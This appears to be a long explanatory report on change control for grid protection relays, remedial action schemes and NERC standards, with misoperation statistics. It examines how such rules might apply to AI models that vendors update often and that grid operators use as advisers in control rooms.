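# Change control for grid protection settings and frequent AI model updates

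## Relay settings, model versions and the question of authority

Change control is the set of rules an organisation follows to propose, study, approve, test, record and, if necessary, reverse a change to a system. Power companies apply it with particular care to protective relays, which disconnect a damaged part of the grid within a fraction of a second, and to the automatic schemes that cut generation or load when an important line fails. In North America, the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) make much of this care mandatory. In the last few years, grid operators have begun to use general-purpose AI models, mostly large language models. Their makers replace these models every few months, often on dates that the grid company does not choose.

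### Faults, relays and settings

A fault is an unwanted path for electric current. It can form when a tree leans on a line, lightning arcs across an insulator, or the insulation of an old cable fails. The current can then rise to many times its normal value, enough to burn conductors and wreck transformers. On a high-voltage line, a fault that lasts more than a few tenths of a second can also throw nearby generators out of step with the rest of the system, and no person can react that quickly.

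A protective relay measures current and voltage, compares them with stored limits many times in each cycle of the alternating current, and sends a trip signal to a circuit breaker when the measurements cross a limit. On a transmission line, the relay typically needs about one cycle (a sixtieth of a second in North America) and the breaker needs another two or three to interrupt the current, so the whole sequence takes less than a tenth of a second.

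A relay setting is a value or piece of logic that tells the relay when to operate and how fast. A modern digital relay can hold hundreds of them. Two are enough to show how they work: the pickup, which is the current above which the relay starts timing, and a time multiplier, which stretches or shortens the delay. A common rule, the "standard inverse" curve of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the operating time in seconds as

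t = T × 0.14 / ((I / P)^0.02 − 1)

where I is the measured current, P the pickup and T the time multiplier. The larger the current, the faster the trip.

Coordination means choosing settings so that the relay nearest a fault trips first and the others wait. For example, relay A sits near the power source and relay B further out on the same line, and both have a pickup of 400 amperes. A fault beyond B draws 4,000 amperes through both, ten times the pickup, so the formula gives a trip time of 2.97 seconds times T. Relay B, with T set to 0.1, trips after 0.30 seconds. Relay A, with T set to 0.2, would trip after 0.59 seconds, but by then B's breaker has opened, the current has stopped and A resets. Only the customers beyond B lose power. If B's breaker jams, A clears the fault as backup, but more customers lose power. The gap of 0.3 seconds leaves room for the breaker to open and for small measurement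 errors.

Suppose large motors starting up beyond B keep tripping it, so an engineer raises B's multiplier to 0.2. The change is reasonable for B alone, but B now trips after 0.59 seconds, the same as A, and the next fault beyond B may black out everyone on the line. A bench test of B would not reveal this, because B does exactly what its new setting prescribes. If A trips for that fault, engineers call it a misoperation, which means that a protection system failed to operate when it should have, or operated when it should not have. A's setting became wrong, although nobody touched it, because B's changed. This is why protection engineers study a new setting together with the settings around it.

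### Remedial action schemes

Relays mostly protect a single line or transformer. A remedial action scheme (RAS) protects a wider area by detecting a predefined grid condition and taking a predefined action.

A power plant with three 500-megawatt units might be connected to the grid by two lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts. At full output, each line carries 750 megawatts. If a storm takes out one line, all 1,500 megawatts shift to the other, which overheats, sags and may also trip. Building a third line would solve the problem but would be expensive. A remedial action scheme (RAS) is cheaper. It monitors the plant's output and the breakers on both lines. If a line opens while the plant is producing more than 1,000 megawatts, the RAS disconnects one unit within a fraction of a second, so the remaining line carries no more than 1,000 megawatts.

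No operator approves that disconnection when it happens. The scheme, like every relay, has authority, meaning permission to act on the grid without a person approving each action. Engineers can grant this authority because they can specify beforehand what will trigger the scheme and what it will then do. They also have to review that authority when the grid around the scheme changes. If the utility builds the third line, the old scheme will keep disconnecting a generator unnecessarily, even though its logic is unchanged.

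### General-purpose models and what changes them

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, explained AI terms for grid engineers in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). Machine learning systems learn from data rather than being explicitly programmed. A large language model is a machine learning system trained on vast amounts of text to understand and generate language. Large language models are the most familiar general-purpose models, meaning AI models trained for many tasks rather than one grid function.

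The machine learning that has reached protection engineering is narrower. PSRC's *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (2023), by a working group of relay specialists in the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), lists two existing applications. One is a neural network used after a breaker opens one phase of a line. It detects whether the remaining arc has gone out, so that the breaker can safely reclose. The other is an optimiser that searches for good settings for distance relays, which estimate how far away a fault is. Each does one job on a known kind of input. Nobody can list in advance the possible inputs to a language model in a control room, because they include whatever an operator types and whatever documents the software attaches.

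An AI model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. A model version is one fixed set of weights that a vendor releases under a distinct identifier. When the vendor trains a successor, everything the model does may change, including behaviour the vendor didn't mean to alter. Further training of an existing model also produces new weights. A utility might train a model on its own outage records to improve its outage reviews and find that it has become worse at another task.

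Other changes can alter a model's answers while its weights and name stay the same. Whoever builds an application usually gives the model a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that precede every question. Adding one sentence to it, such as "flag the request if any field is missing", can change which outages the model flags. Many applications also connect the model to tools and data sources, such as a power-flow program or a library of operating procedures, and a revised procedure can change an answer. The serving software, which runs the model on the vendor's or the utility's computers, can change too. Its owner may store the weights at lower numerical precision to save money, change how randomly the model chooses each word, or cut long documents off earlier.

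A change may come from the model's vendor, the firm that built the application, or the utility itself. How much the vendor can change without anyone else's consent depends partly on which model name the application calls. Vendors commonly offer a fixed version, often with a release date in its identifier, and an alias, which the vendor can point to a newer version without any action by the user. An application that calls the fixed version gets the same weights until the vendor withdraws it, whereas one that calls the alias may get different weights from one day to the next. Using the alias is like owning a relay whose manufacturer can replace the firmware overnight without telling the owner. Fixing the version prevents unannounced changes to the weights, but the vendor can still change the serving software or withdraw the version. A utility that downloads a model with openly published weights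 and runs it on its own machines controls both the serving software and how long the version remains available.

### What AI does in control rooms now

In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations, the minute-by-minute running of the grid, along with an industry survey. NERC held that AI may inform a decision but a human operator should make it.

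For *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a working group of CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023, including 58 system operators. The group then chose five uses for closer study, based on their maturity and the sector's interest in them: forecasting renewable output, assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance, managing alarms and reports, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congested lines. Language models were only beginning to appear at that point. NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, describes its 2024 eGridGPT as the first research effort to bring generative AI into a grid control room. The system analyses procedures, suggests actions and tests them on a physics-based simulation of the grid, and the operator then decides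 what to do.

By August 2025 ERCOT was using conventional machine learning every day. One tool forecasts how much energy the state's batteries will hold, and another forecasts how much power large flexible loads will draw. Both look up to a week ahead and update hourly. The forecast averages the results of seven methods, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. In its review, ERCOT discussed language models only as a possibility, but the possible uses included recommending emergency steps such as load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off customers to save the rest of the system. ERCOT also expected its models to need tuning "on a continuous basis" because the grid keeps changing, so a grid operator can have its own reasons to change a model, regardless of what the vendor does.

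Of the published cases, California's has gone furthest. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) reviews requests to take power plants and lines out of service across much of the western United States. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, staff used to do this largely by hand, gathering historical data from several systems and running calculations on each request. The pilot has since become a production system called Genie, built by the software firm OATI. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reporting on CAISO's presentation at a 2026 IEEE meeting, puts the workload at more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, with about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. It says a set of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out several steps towards a goal) now goes through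 over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. The agents flag anomalies, look up procedures with citations and send alerts about critical outages, but reviewers keep the final authority.

Khuhro is a senior vice president at OATI, and the figures measure speed. They don't include an error rate, and there is no information on which underlying models Genie uses or what happens when a model's maker replaces it with a new version. When the audience asked how to catch events that a model misses, the panellists advised validating each use and each grid area separately rather than assuming that results transfer. They also said a model should not update itself in real time, because a control room needs reproducible and validated behaviour. Alex Anderson of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory warned that language models in general can invent data classes and fail to follow instructions.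 In his laboratory's design, the agents call conventional power-flow programs, and for any action they recommend, they re-run the standard check of whether the grid would survive the loss of a line or generator.

Elsewhere the uses are more modest or still in preparation. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, has a tool from Google's Tapestry project that reviews applications to connect new power plants. Khan (2026), PJM's chief strategy officer, wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*: "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid." The Midwestern operator MISO announced a partnership with Microsoft in January 2026 (Reuters, *Microsoft works with major US electric grid operator*, 2026). According to the American Public Power Association, MISO wants "AI-driven insights to detect, diagnose and respond to grid conditions", which sounds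 like advice to operators but could also cover more. Britain's system operator, NESO, is working with Tapestry too, but on AI for dispatch, which means telling power plants and batteries what to produce. NESO's *The Volta programme* describes the programme.

Several research bodies have built assistants to help operators handle large volumes of alarms and data. EPRI (2026), the US industry's research institute, offers one that answers plain-English questions about alarms and the state of the network. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an alarm tool that was developed from eGridGPT and runs an AI model on the premises. In Germany, the Fraunhofer institute IOSB-AST has shown GridCompanion. VDE (2026) reports that it runs entirely on local infrastructure, can use models such as Mistral Small 4, and does not actively intervene in grid operations. The developers chose local operation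 to keep data with the grid company, but it matters more for change control that nobody outside the company can swap the model.

None of these published accounts describes a general-purpose model with the kind of authority a relay has, but there is pressure to go further. According to the UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026), the number of instructions that NESO's control room issues to balance the British system rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000. The same document describes a possible future with highly autonomous AI throughout the energy system and raises the question of how control and accountability would shift. It also acknowledges that many regulatory frameworks assume static, deterministic systems. The government's separate *Interim AI adoption plan* suggests training models on real operating data to create the "world's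 most experienced control room operator".

Record-keeping lags behind even today's advisory uses of AI. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, a complete inventory of the AI systems they use and their policies for them. The order suggests that the commission did not already have such a list. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) doubted that most utilities could work out afterwards which inputs an AI system had used, what it had done with them and why. For a relay, engineers can usually do this from the settings in force and the event record.

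### Two questions

A utility might run one model version as an adviser for a year, check its recommendations against what happened, and come to trust it with a small class of actions. The vendor might then announce that it will withdraw that version in a few months and offer a better one. The utility would have to decide whether it can apply the grid's change control to a model that changes in this way, and whether the new version can take over the old one's authority or has to earn it again from the start.

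Evidence on whether the grid's change control can work for frequently updated AI models comes from written rules, records of what went wrong after changes to relay settings, vendors' release histories and the practice of other regulated fields. Controlled comparisons of successive versions, and the theory of how much a past record can prove about reliability, help to assess whether authority can pass from one version to the next.

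## What the grid's written rules require before a change

Three NERC standards cover most of what a North American power company must do before it changes its protection and control systems. PRC-027-1 deals with relay settings, PRC-012-2 with remedial action schemes, and CIP-010-4 with the software and configuration of the computers that run the grid. NERC's standards become binding once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US agency that regulates interstate electricity, approves them, and NERC can then fine companies that break them. All three apply to the Bulk Electric System, which is roughly the network at 100 kilovolts and above plus the larger power plants connected to it.

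The standards differ much in who must agree to a change and what the company must show. A utility that wanted to treat an AI model "like a relay" would first have to decide which of these rules to apply.

### Relay settings

NERC's standard PRC-027-1, *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults*, requires each company that owns relays on the Bulk Electric System to set up a process for developing new and revised settings, and to follow it. The standard took effect in the United States on 1 April 2021, according to *New and Modified Standards Enforcement Dates*, a schedule from MRO, one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards.

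Before calculating a new setting, an engineer reviews the data in the short-circuit model, a computer model of the network that calculates how much current a fault would draw at any point. The engineer updates the data where necessary so that the model matches the network as it will be when the setting goes into use. If the model is missing a new transformer, every setting calculated from it may be wrong. The company then checks the settings themselves, and NERC accepts a review by a colleague, an automated checking program or the company's own procedure.

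If the line connects to equipment that another company owns, the engineer also sends the proposed settings to that company. The neighbour must reply, identifying any coordination problems or confirming that it found none. The first company must then deal with any problems before it puts the settings into use. In the earlier example, an engineer raised relay B's time multiplier and left B tripping at the same moment as relay A. If A belonged to a neighbouring company, someone at one of the two companies should notice the problem during this exchange.

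Nobody outside the two companies approves the settings. NERC also allows the owners to agree, based on engineering judgment, to leave some coordination problems as they are. The standard specifies the procedure but lets each company define good coordination, because methods vary with network layout, equipment and experience, and NERC considered a single criterion impractical. This works for relays because engineers can calculate in advance when each one will trip. A utility that used the procedure for a language model would first need its own measure of a good answer.

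Settings can also become wrong when the network around them changes. New power plants and lines usually raise the current that a fault draws, which changes how fast many relays trip. For relay functions that depend on fault current, a company can redo the coordination study at least once every six calendar years. Or it can compare the present fault current with a recorded baseline at least once every six calendar years, and redo the study within the same period if the current has moved by 15% or more. It can also combine the two methods, for example with scheduled studies for its most important lines and fault-current checks for the rest.

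NERC gives an example with a baseline of 10,000 amperes. A check in March 2024 finds 11,250 amperes, a 12.5% rise, so no study is necessary and the baseline stays the same. The next check is due by the end of 2030. If it finds 11,500 amperes, the rise has reached 15%, so the company must complete a study by the same deadline and adopt 11,500 amperes as the new baseline.

The baseline moves only when someone does a study, so small rises in fault current add up until they trigger one. If every check reset the baseline, fault current could double in small steps without triggering a study. A utility that compared each AI model version only with the one before it could likewise miss a large change that built up over many versions.

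NERC chose the six-year interval as a compromise between engineers' time and the risk from gradual changes. It based the 15% limit on the margins that engineers generally leave when they set relays. Both numbers are judgments, and the limit will not suit every pair of relays.

### A margin that shrinks by itself

Suppose two relays protect the same path and both follow the standard inverse curve introduced earlier. The downstream relay has a pickup of 200 amperes and a time multiplier of 0.15. The upstream relay, which is nearer the power source, has a pickup of 400 amperes and a multiplier of 0.18. The engineer wants the upstream relay to wait at least 0.30 seconds longer than the downstream one.

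In the engineer's study, a fault just beyond the downstream relay draws 2,000 amperes through both relays. That is ten times the downstream relay's pickup, so it trips after 0.15 × 2.97, or about 0.45 seconds. The same current is five times the upstream relay's pickup, so that relay would trip after 0.18 × 4.28, or about 0.77 seconds. The margin is about 0.32 seconds, which meets the target.

A few years later a new power plant connects nearby, and the same fault now draws 2,300 amperes, 15% more than before. The downstream relay now trips after about 0.42 seconds and the upstream relay after about 0.71. Both are faster, but the upstream relay has sped up more, so the margin between them has shrunk to about 0.29 seconds. Nobody changed the settings on either relay, so a log of setting changes would be empty.

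At a margin of 0.29 seconds, the settings no longer meet the company's own rule, although the next fault won't necessarily trip both relays, because the target includes some allowance. In this example, the settings stop meeting the rule when fault current has risen by about 10%, but the check doesn't require a study until the rise reaches 15%. At a rise of 12.5%, which needs no study in NERC's illustration, the margin is already below target. NERC treats 15% as a maximum, so a company that leaves thin margins can choose a stricter limit, and in a case like this it should.

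An AI model has a similar weakness if the utility never updates it, because the grid it was tested on keeps changing.

### Setting groups

Some changes in a relay's behaviour need no new study at the time. Most digital relays can store several complete sets of settings, called setting groups, and use one at a time. Engineers study each group in advance for a particular network condition. An operator can then select the group remotely, or the relay can switch automatically when, for example, a breaker opens.

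Suppose the company in the example above takes a nearby line out of service for maintenance, and the fault current falls from 2,000 to 1,000 amperes. The downstream relay would take 0.64 seconds to trip and the upstream relay 1.36 seconds, so a fault that the downstream breaker failed to clear would last much longer. The engineer can prepare a second group for the upstream relay with a multiplier of 0.13. The upstream relay then trips after 0.98 seconds, and the margin is still 0.34 seconds.

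The second group is safe only while the line is out. If the line returns to service and nobody switches the upstream relay back, a 2,000-ampere fault will trip the downstream relay after 0.45 seconds and the upstream relay after 0.56. That 0.11-second margin may be too short for the downstream breaker to open. Besides the settings, the engineer therefore has to study what causes the relay to switch groups, what happens if the switching signal fails, and which group the relay uses when it restarts.

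As PRC-027-1 is worded, its process applies when a company develops new or revised settings. The company therefore reviews setting groups before loading them into the relay, and switching between them later is ordinary operation. This lets a relay change its behaviour within seconds, but only among options that somebody has already studied. A utility could similarly keep two tested model versions available, but this would not cover a version that the vendor released last week.

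### Remedial action schemes

The rules for remedial action schemes (RAS) are stricter than those for relay settings, because an organisation other than the owner has to approve the scheme. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (PRC-012-2) requires the owner of a new or functionally modified RAS to send a description of it to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area. ERCOT, PJM and MISO are the reliability coordinators for their regions.

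The description covers what the scheme monitors, what it does, the studies behind it, how it might interact with other schemes, and what would happen if it failed or acted by mistake. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review it, unless the coordinator and the scheme's owner agree on a different schedule. If the coordinator finds a reliability problem, the owner must resolve it to the coordinator's satisfaction before putting the scheme into service. The owner needs the same approval to retire a scheme.

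NERC gave this job to the coordinator partly because the coordinator can see how schemes in different places affect each other and is less likely to have a business interest in the outcome. NERC recommends a panel with experts in planning, operations, protection, telecommunications and equipment. Involving so many experts in one scheme helps to explain the four months.

The coordinator considers both mistaken actions and failures to act. The earlier RAS, for example, disconnects one unit of a power plant when a line opens. If one faulty component could make the scheme disconnect that unit for no reason, the owner must show that the grid would remain stable, with voltages within limits and no overloaded equipment or cascading failures. A single faulty component that stopped the scheme from acting would let the remaining line overload, so the owner would probably need a duplicate controller.

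These two tests do not apply to a "limited impact" RAS, one that could not cause instability or cascading failures by acting mistakenly or failing to act. When NERC wrote the standard, the western grid's rules already had a similar category. Among other conditions, the failure of such a scheme could not cause the loss of 300 megawatts or more of load, or 1,000 megawatts or more of generation.

The coordinator approves a new RAS before it has any operating record, based on studies of what it will do and what would happen if it went wrong. The utility that came to trust a model version after a year of good recommendations was relying on an operating record, which is not a basis for approval under PRC-012-2. However, part of the standard's approach might suit an AI model. To check that the grid would survive a mistaken action, planners need a complete list of the actions a system can take, but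 they do not need to understand why it takes them.

### What counts as a new scheme

Owners change their schemes from time to time, and it would be wasteful to repeat the whole review for every new cable. PRC-012-2 therefore requires a new review only for a functional modification. NERC defines this as a change to any of the following:

- the grid conditions or outages that the scheme monitors
- the actions that it is designed to take
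- its hardware, unless the new hardware matches the function of the old, which makes it an in-kind replacement
- its logic, unless the change only corrects an existing error
- its level of redundancy, for example by adding or removing a duplicate component

NERC illustrates in-kind replacement with a relay called the CO-11. Replacing it with an IAC-53, a similar device, is in kind. Replacing it with an SEL-451, a microprocessor relay that can do far more, is also in kind as long as the owner uses only the functions that the CO-11 had. If the owner uses the SEL-451 to add new logic, the change becomes a functional modification and needs approval.

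An engineer replacing a CO-11 relay with an SEL-451 can list the CO-11's functions on one page and confirm that the SEL-451 performs them and nothing else. Nobody has such a list for a language model, so if an AI vendor called a new version a drop-in replacement, that claim would have to rest on comparisons of how the two versions behave.

Some changes that affect when a scheme acts do not count as functional modifications. If a study indicates that a RAS should prepare to act when the combined flow on two lines exceeds 450 megawatts instead of 500, the owner can change the number without a new review, provided that nothing else in the scheme changes. The same applies to raising the level at which a scheme sheds load from 1,000 to 1,100 amperes. The rules for ordinary relays are stricter, since a new pickup setting has to go through the PRC-027-1 process.

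By contrast, a change to the network can force a functional modification. In another of NERC's examples, a RAS monitors two lines between a power plant and a city and reduces the plant's output if either one fails. The utility then connects a new customer partway along one line, which splits it and leaves three lines to monitor. The scheme needs new inputs and new logic, so it has to go back to the coordinator, even if it still reduces the plant's output in the same way.

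When an owner proposes a functional modification, only the modified part needs review. The owner must also summarise what the rest of the scheme does, and the coordinator can ask about any of it. This saves a lot of work, and it is reasonable because an engineer can usually change one branch of a scheme's logic without altering the others. A vendor that retrains a model has no equivalent way to mark off the part that changed. A utility that adopted this rule for AI models would probably have to treat every new version as modified throughout.

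After a scheme is approved, the planning coordinator, which is responsible for long-term studies of the area, must evaluate it at least once every five full calendar years. The evaluation must determine whether the scheme still solves the problem it was built for and still works safely alongside other schemes. If the utility in the earlier example builds a third line that makes the old scheme unnecessary, this evaluation should reveal that.

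The owner must also analyse each time the scheme operates or fails to operate, within 120 days or on an agreed schedule. If it finds a deficiency, it has six months to submit a plan for correcting it. At least once every six years, or twelve for a limited impact scheme, it must run a functional test, which feeds the scheme known conditions and checks that the right actions follow. A real operation can replace this test only for the parts that operated, so under PRC-012-2 an operating record can help keep an existing scheme in service.

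### Software on grid computers

The third standard, CIP-010-4, covers the cyber security of computers that could disrupt the grid if someone tampered with them, such as the servers in a large control centre, and of the systems that protect those computers. NERC's *Cyber Security — Configuration Change Management and Vulnerability Assessments* (2024), a marked-up text of the next version, shows the current requirements next to their replacements.

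Suppose a utility wants to install a new version of the program that sorts alarms in its main control room. The utility should already have a baseline configuration for the server, which records the operating system, the commercial and open-source software, any custom software, the open network ports and the security patches. The new version will change that record, so someone with authority has to approve and document the installation.

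Before installing the program, the utility must verify that it came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it, if the vendor provides a way to check. It must also work out which cyber security controls the change could affect. At the most important sites, the utility must first test the new version on a separate test system, or on the live one in a way that limits any harm. If it uses a test system, it must record how that system differs from the live one. After the installation, it must check that the security controls still work and update the baseline within 30 days. At the most important sites, it must also check for changes to the baseline at least once every 35 days and investigate any that nobody authorised.

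These steps are thorough, but they only test whether the cyber security controls still work. In the alarm example, the utility would confirm that the firewall still blocks what it should, the server still records logins and the malware protection still runs. CIP-010-4 does not require anyone to check that the new version still puts the most urgent alarm at the top of the list, so it could pass every step and give operators worse information than before.

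The check on the software's source has a similar limit. It confirms that the utility received the file the vendor meant to send, but that file may still contain the vendor's own mistakes. NERC also excludes the vendor's performance under its contract from this requirement.

Even if a vendor's model update falls under CIP-010, which depends partly on where the model runs, compliance would be little evidence that the model gives good advice. It would, however, produce a good record of what the utility installed, when, and who approved it. That record alone would help utilities that cannot reconstruct what an AI system did.

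### What changes in 2028

On 19 March 2026, in docket RM24-8, FERC approved the next version, CIP-010-5, along with ten other revised cyber security standards. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), also known as Order No. 919, explains why NERC wanted the change. Many companies now use virtual machines, which are software copies of a computer, several of which can share one physical server. A standard built around a fixed list of what each device contains does not suit virtual machines well, because a company can create, copy, move and delete them in minutes.

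NERC's *CIP-010-5* drops the compulsory baseline list and the 30-day deadline for updating it. It instead requires a company to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls". Many software updates will still need authorisation, because NERC lists installing, removing or updating software as examples of changes that may do this. But the company defines which changes qualify. It can also authorise an automated system to make changes, so a person need not approve each one.

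The company must still verify the source and integrity of software and, at the most important sites, test changes in advance, although it can now skip the advance test in certain emergencies. After any authorised change, it must verify that the affected security controls still work properly. As evidence, NERC suggests a record showing that the controls remained effective, or that the company corrected them or reversed the change. The 35-day monitoring also continues, but it now covers unauthorised changes in seven specific areas, including software, network access, malware protection and user accounts.

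The new approach is more flexible. Its focus on behaviour is also closer to what a utility would need for an AI model than a list of installed files, which would miss a change to the vendor's serving software. But CIP-010-5 addresses the behaviour of security controls and, like the current version, does not require anyone to test whether a program's recommendations are good.

FERC was less satisfied with another part of the package, in which NERC proposed to let companies decide for themselves that a requirement was beyond a system's capability. NERC gave the example of a "black box" device with few configuration options. Under the current rules, a company whose equipment cannot meet certain requirements has to apply for an exception. Under the proposal, the company would instead choose an equally effective safeguard of its own.

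FERC agreed that the old procedure was slow but objected that neither it nor NERC would know how many exceptions companies were taking, or why, unless an audit happened to find them. It ordered NERC to write clear criteria, require companies to report each exception and the alternative safeguard, and send FERC a combined report every year without publishing any company's name. Companies will not need approval in advance. A regulator facing frequent changes to AI models might similarly give up some prior approval in return for regular reports.

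FERC did not settle how the rules apply to software that runs on somebody else's computers. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked it to address cloud services explicitly, but FERC replied that this was outside the scope of the proceeding. The gap affects many AI models, because they run on the vendor's machines. A utility remains legally responsible even so. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), a law firm's guide to the order, warns that companies must still demonstrate compliance when a vendor does the work. During an audit, they may need documents from the vendor overnight, or one of the vendor's experts to explain how its controls work. The firm advises companies to require this support in their vendor contracts.

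The order took effect on 26 May 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). The standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028, the first day of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after the order took effect. ReliabilityFirst, another regional enforcement body, confirms that date in its *CMEP August 2026 Update Letter* (2026). Ontario will enforce CIP-010-5 from the same day, according to IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026).

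Companies can also adopt the new standards early, at 6, 12 or 18 months after the order took effect. The first of these dates was in late November 2026. NERC has scheduled an online session for 7 December 2026 to discuss the changes and early adoption (ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026)). For companies that don't adopt early, CIP-010-4 remains in force until mid-2028.

NERC first invited comments on this project in March 2016, so CIP-010-5 will have taken more than twelve years to become mandatory. PRC-027-1 was quicker but still took more than five years to go from the NERC board's vote in November 2015 to enforcement in April 2021. ReliabilityFirst's August 2026 list of approved standards not yet in effect includes no replacement for PRC-027-1 or PRC-012-2. If vendors replace their models every few months, a rule written for one model would be out of date long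 before it became mandatory. The rules would have to specify what a utility must show about any new version, and leave the details to documents that the utility can revise more quickly.

### Changes that go ahead without a study

The grid's standards do not require engineers to restudy every change before it takes effect.

NERC explains that PRC-027-1 lets a company change settings immediately when unforeseen circumstances require it, and tell its neighbours afterwards. For example, if a relay fails on a winter night and the only spare is a different model, the crew may have to install it with settings that an engineer works out within the hour. The same exception covers changes that arise while engineers are commissioning equipment, investigating a misoperation or doing maintenance. The company still has to use its own process to develop the settings, but its neighbours lose the chance to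 object before the new settings are live.

Another exception lets the owner of a RAS correct mistakes in its logic without asking the coordinator for a new review. For example, a programmer may have made a scheme wait for both of two lines to open when it should act if either one does. The exemption makes sense for logic that people can read, because an engineer can see that the correction replaces an "and" with an "or" and changes nothing else. A vendor that retrains an AI model to correct one kind of mistake can't easily show that the rest of the model's behaviour is the same. If utilities copied this exemption for AI models, a vendor could describe almost any update as a correction.

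A lot of equipment is also outside the standards. PRC-027-1 covers relays that detect faults on the Bulk Electric System, which leaves out most of the local lines that deliver power to homes and businesses, where relays with settings like those in the example above are common. CIP-010-4 exempts companies whose systems all fall into NERC's lowest category of impact. Many utilities apply similar procedures to this equipment anyway, but whether anyone has to study a change first depends on the company's own engineering rules and sometimes on a state regulator.

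## What operating records show about changes to protection settings

NERC collects a report on every protection system misoperation on the Bulk Electric System, along with the total number of protection system operations. According to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025), owners reported 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%. They attributed 26% of the misoperations to incorrect settings, which rank with relay failures as the most common causes. Engineers had presumably reviewed most of those settings before applying them.

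### How owners count misoperations

ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) quotes NERC's definition of a misoperation, which also includes a trip that comes too late. The definition applies to a "composite protection system", meaning all the relays and related equipment that together protect one line, transformer or generator. So if one of a line's two sets of relays fails but the other trips in time, the owner has no misoperation to report.

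The owner assigns each misoperation to one of ten causes. "Incorrect settings" covers errors in the values an engineer issued, including those caused by an inaccurate network model. "As-left personnel errors" are mistakes a crew leaves behind after a job, such as loading settings into the wrong relay or leaving a test switch open. If the same mistake trips a line while the crew is still on site, the trip doesn't count as a misoperation.

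The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the number of operations. WECC is the regional enforcement body for the western grid, which covers the western United States and Canada and a small part of Mexico. Its *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives a rate of 4.55% for 2024. Incorrect settings caused 88 of the 214 misoperations (41%), so about 1.9% of all operations went wrong because of settings.

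In the ReliabilityFirst region, which includes much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic area, the overall rate was higher but settings played a smaller part. Teafatiller's *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* reports 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations, a rate of 7.22%. Relay failures were the most common cause, with 29. Incorrect settings caused 23 (1.2% of operations) and as-left errors caused 15 (0.8%).

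These percentages can't be converted into the chance that a settings change goes wrong, because owners don't tell NERC how many settings they change. The number of misoperations also depends on how many faults occur. Suppose a utility changes the settings on 1,000 relays and makes a mistake on ten. In a quiet year, two of the ten might meet a fault that exposes the mistake, and in a stormy year six might. The utility would then report three times as many misoperations, although its engineers had done equally good work. Some of the wrong settings may also be many years old, or may have been right until the network around them changed.

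### Rates since 2020

Across North America, the rate fell from 6.4% in 2020 to 5.6% in 2024. NERC found that the improvement in 2024 over the previous four years was statistically significant for the continent as a whole and for three of NERC's six regions. The western and ReliabilityFirst regions had no significant trend, and the northeastern region got worse.

Part of the improvement comes from the rise in operations, because the rate is misoperations divided by operations. Between 2023 and 2024, misoperations fell by 3% while operations rose by 8%, so most of the drop in the rate came from the larger number of operations. The western figures for 2025 are a clearer example. WECC counted 41 misoperations in 860 operations in the second quarter, a rate of 4.8%. In the third quarter it counted 41 again, but in 1,208 operations, and the rate fell to 3.4%, the lowest it had ever recorded. WECC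 noted that the high number of operations was responsible.

The four quarterly editions of WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) together record 172 misoperations in 4,079 operations in 2025, or 4.2%. Incorrect settings caused 70 of the misoperations, again 41%. That share varied widely during the year. It was 51% in the first quarter, when WECC attributed 19 of 37 misoperations to settings, and 32% in the fourth.

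Western misoperations, 2020 to 2025:

| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate | Caused by incorrect settings | Settings cases as a share of operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4,323 | 204 | 4.72% | 62 | 1.4% |
| 2021 | 4,391 | 227 | 5.17% | 76 | 1.7% |
| 2022 | 4,075 | 207 | 5.08% | 73 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | 4,138 | 196 | 4.74% | 55 | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 4,698 | 214 | 4.55% | 88 | 1.9% |
| 2025 | 4,079 | 172 | 4.22% | 70 | 1.7% |

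The overall western rate has fallen every year since 2021, but the part caused by settings has not. The improvement came from declines in other categories, such as faulty measurement circuits and unexplained cases.

In Texas, however, the rate rose from 4.6% to 6.0% in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). Errors in settings, logic and design were still the largest group, at about a quarter of the total, but the sharp increases were in measurement circuits, communications and unknown causes. In MRO's region, in the centre of the continent, the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen expected a similar figure for 2025.

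### What goes wrong with settings

WECC looked more closely at 104 western misoperations from 2024 that involved incorrect settings, logic errors or design errors. In 70, a relay tripped unnecessarily during a fault elsewhere, and in another 25, one tripped with no fault at all. The other nine were failures to trip or slow trips, which are usually more dangerous because the fault stays on the system for longer. This split reflects engineers' general preference for a relay that trips too readily over one that may not trip.

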